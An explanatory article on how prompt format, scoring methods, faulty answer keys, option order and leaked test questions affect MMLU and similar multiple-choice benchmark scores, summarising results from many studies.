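# How prompt format and leaked test questions affect MMLU and other multiple-choice benchmark scores

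## What MMLU measures and what Anthropic reported in 2023

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question offers four answers, and the answer key marks one as correct. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks that answer. Developers have reported this score for nearly every major model, and it became a common shorthand for how much a model knows.

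Two problems make an MMLU score hard to interpret. Small changes in a question's layout can change a model's answer. The questions have also been on the public internet for years, so they may be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, using questions that students had gathered by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and for graduate school admission. Random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The paper's estimate of expert performance, about 89.8%, rests partly on guesses where exam statistics were unavailable. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions did no better than chance. Researchers still use MMLU to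 test current systems. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), for example, includes it in a comparison that covers GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### How a model takes the test

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An MMLU prompt therefore has to turn an exam question into a text whose natural continuation is an answer. The original layout opens with a line naming the subject, gives up to five solved questions, and then sets the test question and stops after the word "Answer:". Here is an invented example in that layout, with one solved question instead of five:

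```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer: B

What causes the phases of the Moon?
A. The Earth's shadow
B. Clouds above the Moon
C. The changing angle at which we see its sunlit half
D. Changes in the Sun's brightness
Answer:
```

The letters A to D are the option labels. The solved question shows the model the answer format, a technique called few-shot prompting. Most published MMLU scores are "5-shot", meaning the prompt includes five solved questions from the same subject.

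There is more than one way to get the model's answer at this point. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives a probability of 35% to the word "The", 30% to C, 15% to A and very little to B or D. Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the four labels and took the most likely one. This method, called first-token scoring, gives C, so the model earns the point. A second method lets the model generate text and takes the letter from that. This model would begin a sentence with "The" and lose the point if the grading program accepts only a bare letter.

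The third method ignores the label as a separate choice and asks how probable the model finds each complete answer, label and wording together. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the program adds up the logarithms of their probabilities:

log P(answer) = log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so some programs divide by the number of tokens to compensate. Unlike in first-token scoring, the phrasing of an answer also affects its score, so a false answer in everyday words can score higher than a true one in unusual words.

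These choices had large effects on the scores of open models in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA model scored far below Meta's published figure. To find out why, Hugging Face ran the same models through three MMLU programs and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models.

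| Model | First-token scoring | Letter read from generated text | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under the third method and lost its lead over Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B rose from roughly chance to 33%, possibly because a weak model may favour the right wording without being able to connect it to a letter. Scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed. The whole-answer program left out the subject line and added the words "Question:" and "Choices:".

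### Four "minor but important" challenges

A few months later, Anthropic, which develops Claude, described its own trouble with the test in a blog post for people who work on AI policy. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, by Deep Ganguli, Nicholas Schiefer, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is dated 4 October 2023. It covers six kinds of evaluation, from less to more challenging, starting with multiple-choice tests. It lists four "minor but important" challenges with MMLU.

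The first problem Anthropic describes is that MMLU is so widely used that its questions are likely to appear in the text models are trained on. Anthropic compares this to students seeing an exam in advance. It does not report finding MMLU questions in any particular training set.

The second concerns format. According to Anthropic, changing the labels from (A) to (1), changing the parentheses from (A) to [A], or adding a space between the label and the answer can change accuracy by about 5%, even though the question being asked stays the same. The figure has been widely useful as a warning, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic names no model and gives no data. Anthropic also doesn't say whether 5% is a typical change or the largest it saw, or whether it means percentage points or a share of the score. (For a model at 70%, 5% of the score is 3.5 points.) The figure is best read as a report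 from people who had often run the test on the models of 2023. Researchers have since measured such effects in controlled experiments.

Third, laboratories run the test differently. Some use few-shot prompting or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic says both are known to raise MMLU scores. Fourth, the benchmark's makers may not have proofread it carefully, since Anthropic found some questions with incorrect answer keys and others that were unanswerable.

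The same part of the post describes a misleading result on a second multiple-choice test, the Bias Benchmark for QA, where a score of 0 means no social bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 without answering the questions. The team was pleased with the scores until a colleague asked whether the models were answering at all.

### One model, several published scores

In May 2024, Stanford researchers Mai and Liang quantified the third point in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They tested 25 models with HELM, the university's open framework for evaluating language models. They gave every model the same five solved questions per subject and, as far as they could, the same prompt. They then compared their results with the scores that the developers had reported.

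| Model | Reported by developer | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen1.5 (72B) | 77.5 | 77.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma (7B) | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

Some rankings changed between the developers' figures and HELM's. Claude 2.1 was a point ahead of Qwen1.5 in the developers' figures but almost four points behind on HELM. Claude 3 Opus kept its lead over GPT-4, which was 0.4 points as reported and 2.2 on HELM.

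All eight models that outsiders could reach only through a company's interface scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, all but one scored within 2 points of the reported figure, and the differences went in both directions. This does not show that companies inflated their scores, because a developer can fit the prompt to its own model, and a common prompt may suit some models badly. In 2023, Anthropic had complained that HELM gave a misleading impression of Claude by not using the conversational format on which Claude was trained. Mai and Liang used that format for the Claude 2 models because the interface rejected anything else, but the gap for Claude 2.1 was still the largest of all.

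Scores also differed because of the testing method. Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, obtained with an elaborate chain-of-thought procedure, with GPT-4's ordinary 5-shot score of 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's own 5-shot score was lower than GPT-4's, at 83.7%. Mai and Liang also had to give up first-token scoring because the interfaces to many newer models, including Claude 3, did not provide token probabilities. They read the letter from generated text instead, but Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab count such cases, where a rigid grading program rejects a correct answer, as a separate category of benchmark flaw, alongside ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

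### Wrong answers in the key

Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, against the original sources where possible. The corrected subset is called MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault. Because the sample gives small subjects more weight than they have in the full test, the team estimated a separate rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole.

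The reviewers sorted the faults into five types: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and a key that points to the wrong option. Many look like copying errors. In college chemistry, the second line of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. In a formal logic question, the key marks one formula as correct and another as wrong, though they differ only in a redundant pair of brackets. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions and a wrong key in about a third of the sample.

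Removing the faulty virology questions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 60% to 91% and the largest Llama 3.1 model's from 57% to 93%, which put Llama ahead. Only 43 sound questions were left in the sample, so Llama's lead amounts to about one question, but both models' gains of more than 30 points are much larger than that.

In December 2026 Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys in another way, as EconoTimes reported in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer and the key gave another. MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong on 34 of them. Yue and Vance found it wrong on 29 more and could not settle the last six. The models' shared answer was right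 on 61 of the 63 questions with wrong keys.

One of the questions is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the US buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

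Agreement among models is generally weaker evidence than the 63-out-of-63 result suggests, because models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 71 models on HELM's MMLU data. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for independent guesses among three wrong options. Some of that agreement must come from wrong answer keys, which mark two right answers as a shared error. Harder tests also call for more caution. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a hand check of three suspect questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

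Searching for questions on which all 12 models choose the same answer other than the key also misses many errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions, and this search would have missed 51 of them (60%).

### What wrong keys do to the top of the scale

Suppose the key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions. A model answers a share *a* of the soundly keyed questions correctly, and on the rest it happens to match the wrong key a share *g* of the time. Its score is

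S = a(1 − e) + g·e

A model that knows every answer has *a* = 1 and *g* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. Yue and Vance's set has 114 known wrong keys (85 plus 29), or 2.1% of the questions, which puts the ceiling at 97.9%. The real ceiling is probably lower. Unanimity caught only 40% of the 85. If it catches the same share elsewhere, the 29 new ones imply about 72 wrong keys among the questions that MMLU-Redux had not corrected, which would make *e* about 2.9%. The 6.49% from Gema and colleagues would give a ceiling of 93.5%, but it includes unclear questions, on which a good model may still match the key.

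The formula also allows a model to score above the ceiling if *g* is high, most obviously because the model has already seen the answer key. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well or better on faulty questions than on sound ones, and suggested memorisation as a reason. There is another possible explanation for law. Many of those questions are faulty because they don't state that US law applies, and a model that assumes it does will match the key without having seen it.

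Strong models' scores are close together under this ceiling. With *e* at 2.9%, a model that knows 99% of the material and one that knows 96% score less than three points apart. On 14,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 90% by about half a point either way, which is more than the 0.4 points that separated Claude 3 Opus from GPT-4 in their developers' reports. A 5-point shift from a change of brackets would be larger than either gap. In 2020, when GPT-3 scored 46 points below the estimate for human experts, a shift of that size would have made little difference to how anyone interpreted the result.

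## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the question

Researchers measure the format effects that Anthropic described by keeping the questions fixed, changing one feature of the prompt and counting how many answers change.

Most of the early experiments changed the order of the answer options. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changes models' answers, and suspected that this happens mostly when a model assigns similar probabilities to its top options. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the effect to a bias toward certain option labels. For example, a model may choose A more often regardless of the text next to it. In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues showed that reordering can also change models' leaderboard rankings.

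### Counting only repeated successes

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models on the original MMLU and on two versions with the answer choices randomly shuffled. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original order and a shuffled one, then averaged the scores over the two shuffles. All ten models scored lower than on the original test. Llama 3 70B Instruct had the smallest relative drop, 6.2%, from 80.3% to 75.3%. Falcon 40B Instruct had the largest, 27.2%, from 54.7% to 39.8%.

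These figures don't show that accuracy falls when the order changes, despite the paper's title. The new metric counts a question only if the model also answers it correctly in the original order, so the new score can never exceed the original one, and it will be lower for any model that guesses. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. It scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 70% in either order. Its chance of guessing a question right in both orders is 1/16, so it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/16 = 62.5% on the new metric.

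For a model of this kind, the loss is a quarter of its original error rate. Llama 3 70B Instruct was wrong on 19.7% of questions, so guessing would account for a loss of 4.9 points, and it lost 5.0. For Falcon, guessing would account for 11.3 of the 14.9 points lost. Across the ten models, it would account for at least about three quarters of the loss. The rest may be a real effect of order, but a model that guesses between two plausible options instead of four would also lose more.

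Shuffling can also make a question harder. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, and shuffling removes that order.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often answers change with the option order from which labels the changing answers favour, two effects that a single bias score mixes. They ask each four-option question four times, moving the options along one place each time (ABCD, DABC, CDAB, BCDA), so that every answer text appears once next to every label.

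One example is a school science question about the type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answered A in all four orders of the options. It was right when A was heat, but in the other orders it chose electrical, solar and light.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer text changes. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the four labels' shares of the answers to those questions. It is zero if the answers are spread evenly across the labels.

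If a model keeps choosing the same text, right or wrong, that text passes through each label once, so the model's four answers fall evenly on the labels. Only questions that flip can make the overall shares uneven. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on label r. The share of all answers on label r is then

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives

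f(r) − 1/4 = F × (g(r) − 1/4)

Each label's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the flipping questions, so the same holds for the standard deviation:

spread of all answers over the labels = flip rate × positional skew

Suppose a model flips on 20% of questions and always answers A on those. Its positional skew is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = 0.433, and the spread is 0.2 × 0.433 = 0.087. Overall, A receives 40% of the answers and the other labels 20% each. A second model could flip on 80% of questions, answering A on about 44% of those and dividing the rest evenly among the other labels. It would have the same overall shares and the same spread, although it flips on four times as many questions.

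The identity holds only if every option appears equally often in every position. In a benchmark's original order, even a perfect model would answer A more often than D if the answer key had more As than Ds.

Ok and colleagues measured both quantities for 41 open checkpoints (released versions of models) on 12 benchmarks, including 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. More accurate models flipped far less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer. At 90% accuracy, at most 40% of four-option questions can flip. But the correlation was still −0.88 where this limit had no effect. Flips were most common when a model's two leading options had similar probabilities, which fits what Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected. The positional skew followed the models' label preferences.

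### What the corrections repair

Zheng and colleagues' method corrects for order effects by estimating how much a model favours each label, then dividing the model's label probabilities by that estimate. The estimate comes from asking a small sample of questions with the answer options in every order. If a model gives A 45% and B 40%, and its estimated preferences are 35% for A and 20% for B, the corrected values are 1.29 and 2.0, so the answer changes from A to B.

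Another method is to ask the model each question twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order, and multiply the two probabilities of each answer text. An answer labeled A in one prompt is labeled D in the other, so a preference that falls steadily from A to D cancels out. A preference for A and D over B and C remains.

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on benchmarks with at least three options. The second column of the table shows how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, when the correct answer always has one label instead of another. The third shows how many pairs of models swap ranks when the order of the options changes.

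| Correction | Accuracy range (points) | Pairs that change places (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always answered wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| Divide out label preference | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Combine with reversed order | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Dividing out the label preference lowers the positional skew but leaves the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining the results from an order and its reversal removes about a third of the flips and makes rankings more stable. However, about two in five of the questions that stop flipping settle on a wrong answer, usually the one the model already chose most often.

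### Closed models and the need to repeat a prompt

In these experiments, the open models always return the same answer to the same prompt because the program takes the label with the highest probability. Closed models can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so an answer that changes after reordering might have changed without it.

Ok and colleagues therefore gave three OpenAI models the 535 MMLU questions in four orders and repeated the original order once. The models replied with a single letter. The table shows how often two replies to a question differed.

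| Model | Same prompt repeated (%) | Options reordered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Luna changed a fifth of its answers when the options were reordered, but this overstates the effect of option order because Luna also changed answers when the same prompt was repeated. The rate with reordering was only 4.2 points higher, though this is the only one of the three differences that is statistically distinguishable from zero. Luna's flip rate over all four orders, 34.2%, is even more misleading because four replies have more chances to disagree than two.

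None of the three models showed a detectable preference for particular labels. The sample is small (1.7% of 535 questions is nine questions), so the test could miss a slight effect. But it gives no sign that GPT-6.1 Sol has the problem with answer order that researchers found in the open models of 2023 and 2024.

### The character between the examples

Some of the largest reported effects come from changes to the layout. A few-shot prompt separates its solved examples with a character, usually a line break. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 separators, including the line break. MMLU scores with the best and worst separators differed by 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 29 for Gemma 2 9B and 45.6 for GPT-4o, which scored 33.0% with a question mark and 78.6% with an at sign.

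The GPT-4o figure needs care, partly because only the question mark and the colon took the model's score below 60%. Su and colleagues also had to write a new rule for reading GPT-4o's answers from its replies, because the standard one failed. The new rule probably still missed some correct answers, since even with the ordinary line break GPT-4o scored 67%, 13 points below Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers they took from label probabilities.

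Su and colleagues also report that the choice of character can put any model in first place. Their full results support this only if different models can be given different characters. When the three smaller models all get the same character, Llama 3.1 8B never comes first.

Telling the model which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's average MMLU score by 14 points and those of the two Llama models by about 3. A version of Llama 3.2 3B that the team had fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data scored between 57.0% and 58.1% with each of the 30 characters, so even a small model is not necessarily sensitive to the choice of separator.

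### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They wrote 12 prompt templates with different instructions, labels and answer formats. Some of the changes, such as replacing A) with [A] or 1, are like those in Anthropic's post. They did not test MMLU, but three of their six benchmarks are also multiple-choice.

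On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates when it was scored by the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when the model wrote a reply and another language model judged whether the reply matched the correct answer. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Human graders agreed closely with the judge.

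This is strong evidence that option probabilities can misrepresent what a model would answer. However, the comparison changes two things at once, since the second test lets the model write freely and also grades its answers more flexibly.

A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Human graders checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the model answered 86% of the questions either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficult science benchmark, that share was 52%. The model's replies involved no random sampling, so the templates caused the changes in outcome on the other 48%.

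Reading answers from free text, a step called answer extraction, also introduces errors. In 2025, Molfese and colleagues found that the usual extraction methods often underestimate models' abilities, and that language models used as extractors make systematic mistakes. They also describe a trade-off between strict answer formats, which make grading easier, and free-form reasoning, which can improve the answers.

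### Typos and other damage to the text

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Hua and colleagues. It reports that typos alone lower Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%, and that a single change to the prompt alters the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Their changes fall into four groups: damage to words, such as typos or extra spaces; padding around the prompt, such as quotation marks; added text, such as a persona; and paraphrases. The table shows the points lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over MMLU and five other multiple-choice benchmarks.

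| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two studies conflict partly because they changed different things. Hua and colleagues left the question's wording intact, while typos damage it. The typos were also heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of being selected for one. Paraphrasing, which is closer to what Hua and colleagues did, lowered most models' scores very little, though GPT-5 was an exception.

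Reporting the worst change in each group also makes the losses look larger. If six changes had no real effect and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of the six would still show an average loss of about 1.3 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they cannot separate this noise from the effect of the prompt. They treat their estimate of the variation due to the prompt as an upper limit.

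The 63% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the ranking of six models changes if any one of their 15 pairs swaps places. If the pairs swapped independently, a 6.4% chance for each would produce 63%. Models with nearly equal scores could easily swap by chance.

Scoring may affect these results too, because the grading program accepts an option only inside a required answer tag and may mark a correct reply wrong if the tag is missing. Even on the unaltered questions, GPT-5 averaged 74.0%, below the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 75.7%. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may also have lowered its score.

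But scoring cannot explain the whole effect. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, the team left out every question for which no answer could be extracted. Typos, deleted function words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, and from 93.0% to 90.6% when the model reasoned before answering. These figures are averages over the three kinds of changes, so they don't depend on picking the worst one. With more than 80,000 question-and-prompt combinations, chance is also an unlikely explanation.

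## Evidence that test questions leak, and what leakage does to scores

Evidence of contamination has to address whether MMLU's questions are available online, whether a particular model trained on them, and how much that training raised its score. Each needs separate evidence, because a model's training data may not include a question that is online, and training on a question may not change the model's answer.

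### How much of MMLU is online

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their program sends each question and its correct answer to Google, then uses GPT-5 to check whether any result contains the question in the same or nearly the same words. A page that only explains the relevant fact doesn't count. The program found 45% of the sampled questions from MMLU, 47% from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and almost none from HellaSwag (a test about everyday events). Questions from student exams were more likely to be online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites.

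The true share for MMLU is probably higher. The team checked the program against a manual search for 229 questions from the 12 benchmarks. About 86% of the questions the program flagged were online, but it missed nearly half of those that people found. The result also depends on the search engine. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports finding only 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions with Tavily, a search service that did much worse than Google in Balepur and colleagues' comparison.

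Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the program found online and 75% on the others. The models may have memorised the questions found online, or those questions may be easier. A question that many websites copy probably covers standard material, which textbooks and lecture notes also explain.

On the other benchmarks, there is little sign that a question's being online is enough to raise scores. On TruthfulQA, the same models scored 76% on the questions found online and 78% on the rest. They did worse on the questions found online in eight of the 12 benchmarks, though many of the differences are small. Removing those questions from all 12 benchmarks lowered no model's average by more than 1.4 points and did not change the ranking of the ten models.

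### Which models trained on the questions

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French-English models, includes such a search of the training data for the open OLMo models. The exact text of 24% of MMLU's questions appears in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. One source was an educational website that had posted many of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. The search misses copies with different formatting and wrongly counts generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

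OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matching questions than on the rest, but Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B also scored higher on them, by 8.4 and 6.4 points. These models may have trained on the same web pages, or the questions may be easier, so this gap is as hard to interpret as the one in BenchMarker.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of leaked questions in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes one such test on four open base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-trained. After answering a question, a base model will often write another in the same format. The test removes the usual stopping point and checks whether the new questions come from the benchmark.

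Output counts as a leak only if it contains a complete test question, all its options and the correct answer together, ignoring capitals and spacing. The question just asked and the solved examples in the prompt don't count. In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, made by the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from OpenBookQA, an elementary science test. It then wrote 15 more questions in the order of the test file, and 14 were exact matches. On HumanEval, a programming test, it reproduced a problem including the misspelling "examble". Coincidence can't plausibly explain these matches, but they don't show whether Baidu added the tests to its training data deliberately or collected them from the web by accident.

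The table shows the share of each test that the models reproduced. GPQA-Main is the larger set of science questions from which GPQA-Diamond comes.

| Base model | MMLU (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | GPQA-Main (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hy3-preview | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 6.9 | 85.4 | 34.6 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the models could write 4,096 tokens after a GPQA question and 1,024 after an OpenBookQA question, but only 256 after an MMLU question. A few short questions fit in 256 tokens, but some long ones do not. ERNIE's 6.9%, or about 970 questions, is therefore a minimum. A rate of zero also does not prove that a model's training data was clean.

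### Correcting a score for leaked questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes an adjusted score called Anti-Hack, which marks every leaked question wrong. If a model answers C of N questions correctly, and L of those C were leaked, its score falls from C/N to (C − L)/N. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes it from first to last among the four models. The others lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

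This adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question without the leak. On OpenBookQA, it cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%, below the 25% that guessing would give. DeepSeek's model, with no detected leak, scores 95.8% on the same test, so ERNIE could probably have answered most of the questions without the leak.

The last two columns show ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it reproduced and its accuracy on the rest. They are calculated from the study's published scores and leak rates.

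| Benchmark | Original score (%) | Adjusted score (%) | Accuracy on reproduced questions (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.9 | 80.6 | 92 | 87 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 |

On MMLU and OpenBookQA, ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it didn't reproduce. The gap is much larger on GPQA-Main, where the DeepSeek and MiMo models both scored 51% on the whole test. If ERNIE had answered only 50% of the reproduced GPQA questions correctly, its score would have been about 9 points lower, but the adjusted score is 26 points lower.

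Both methods can also correct too little, because the probe misses reworded copies and any questions that ERNIE may have learned in training but didn't reproduce. Counting a match on the question text alone raises ERNIE's match rate from 6.9% to 11.3% on MMLU and from 34.6% to 44.6% on GPQA-Main.

The adjustment lowers the scores even of models with few leaks. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model can write the second sentence after reading the first. According to the study, these matches are not evidence of leakage, but the adjustment still subtracts them from the scores. They account for about a third of the DeepSeek model's 1.5-point loss.

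### How much leaked multiple-choice questions raise a score

Measuring the effect of leakage directly requires training models on known numbers of leaked questions. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They mixed questions from seven benchmarks with fixed answer options, taking about a fifth from MMLU. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted others several times at random points. The table shows accuracy in percent.

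| Model size (parameters) | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Including four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the largest model's accuracy by almost 16 points, though the questions were a tiny part of that data. One copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text.

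These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a 2022 study recommended. Developers now use much more text (over 200 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 70B), which weakens the effect of leaked questions. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in training and then trained the smallest model on another 100 tokens per parameter of new text, the advantage disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. Part of it remained when they repeated the same text instead. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication that also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after the same amount of further training.

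Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies each of four benchmarks, not including MMLU, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

One cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate at a step and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step s that remains at step T is

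w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

With a learning rate of γ = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, about 5% of the update remains after 100,000 steps. In the team's experiments, the effect of leaked questions faded faster than this formula implies. They estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo 7B the first 40%. This forgetting doesn't protect scores from leaked questions that appear late in training.

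*Gaperon* tested late leakage by adding benchmark test sets to the last stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% on MMLU when trained with the test sets and 52.0% when trained without them. For the 24-billion-parameter model, the scores were 79.8% and 52.2%.

Memorisation may not explain the whole gain. The contaminated 8-billion-parameter models also scored up to 17 points higher on CareQA, a medical test held out of the training data. This could reflect related knowledge or practice with the question format.

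The team also found that when benchmark questions made up more than 75% of the training mix, the models memorised them and scored extremely low if the test format differed even slightly from the training format. Leakage on that scale is unlikely to happen by accident.

### Tests that require a written solution

Two controlled studies from January 2026 used tests where the model writes its own answer, so their results don't transfer directly to MMLU. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the number of problems solved, but scores jumped at around 100 copies.

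The gains came from memorised solutions. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them, just like the clean models. But models this small can hardly solve any competition problems, so the experiment can't show whether leaked problems would help a more capable model solve similar ones.

It takes fewer leaked copies of a question to raise scores on multiple-choice tests than on tests that require written solutions, because the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. A written solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token can spoil it. If a model sampling at random has a 99% chance of producing each token of a memorised solution, it will reproduce a 200-token solution only 13% of the time.

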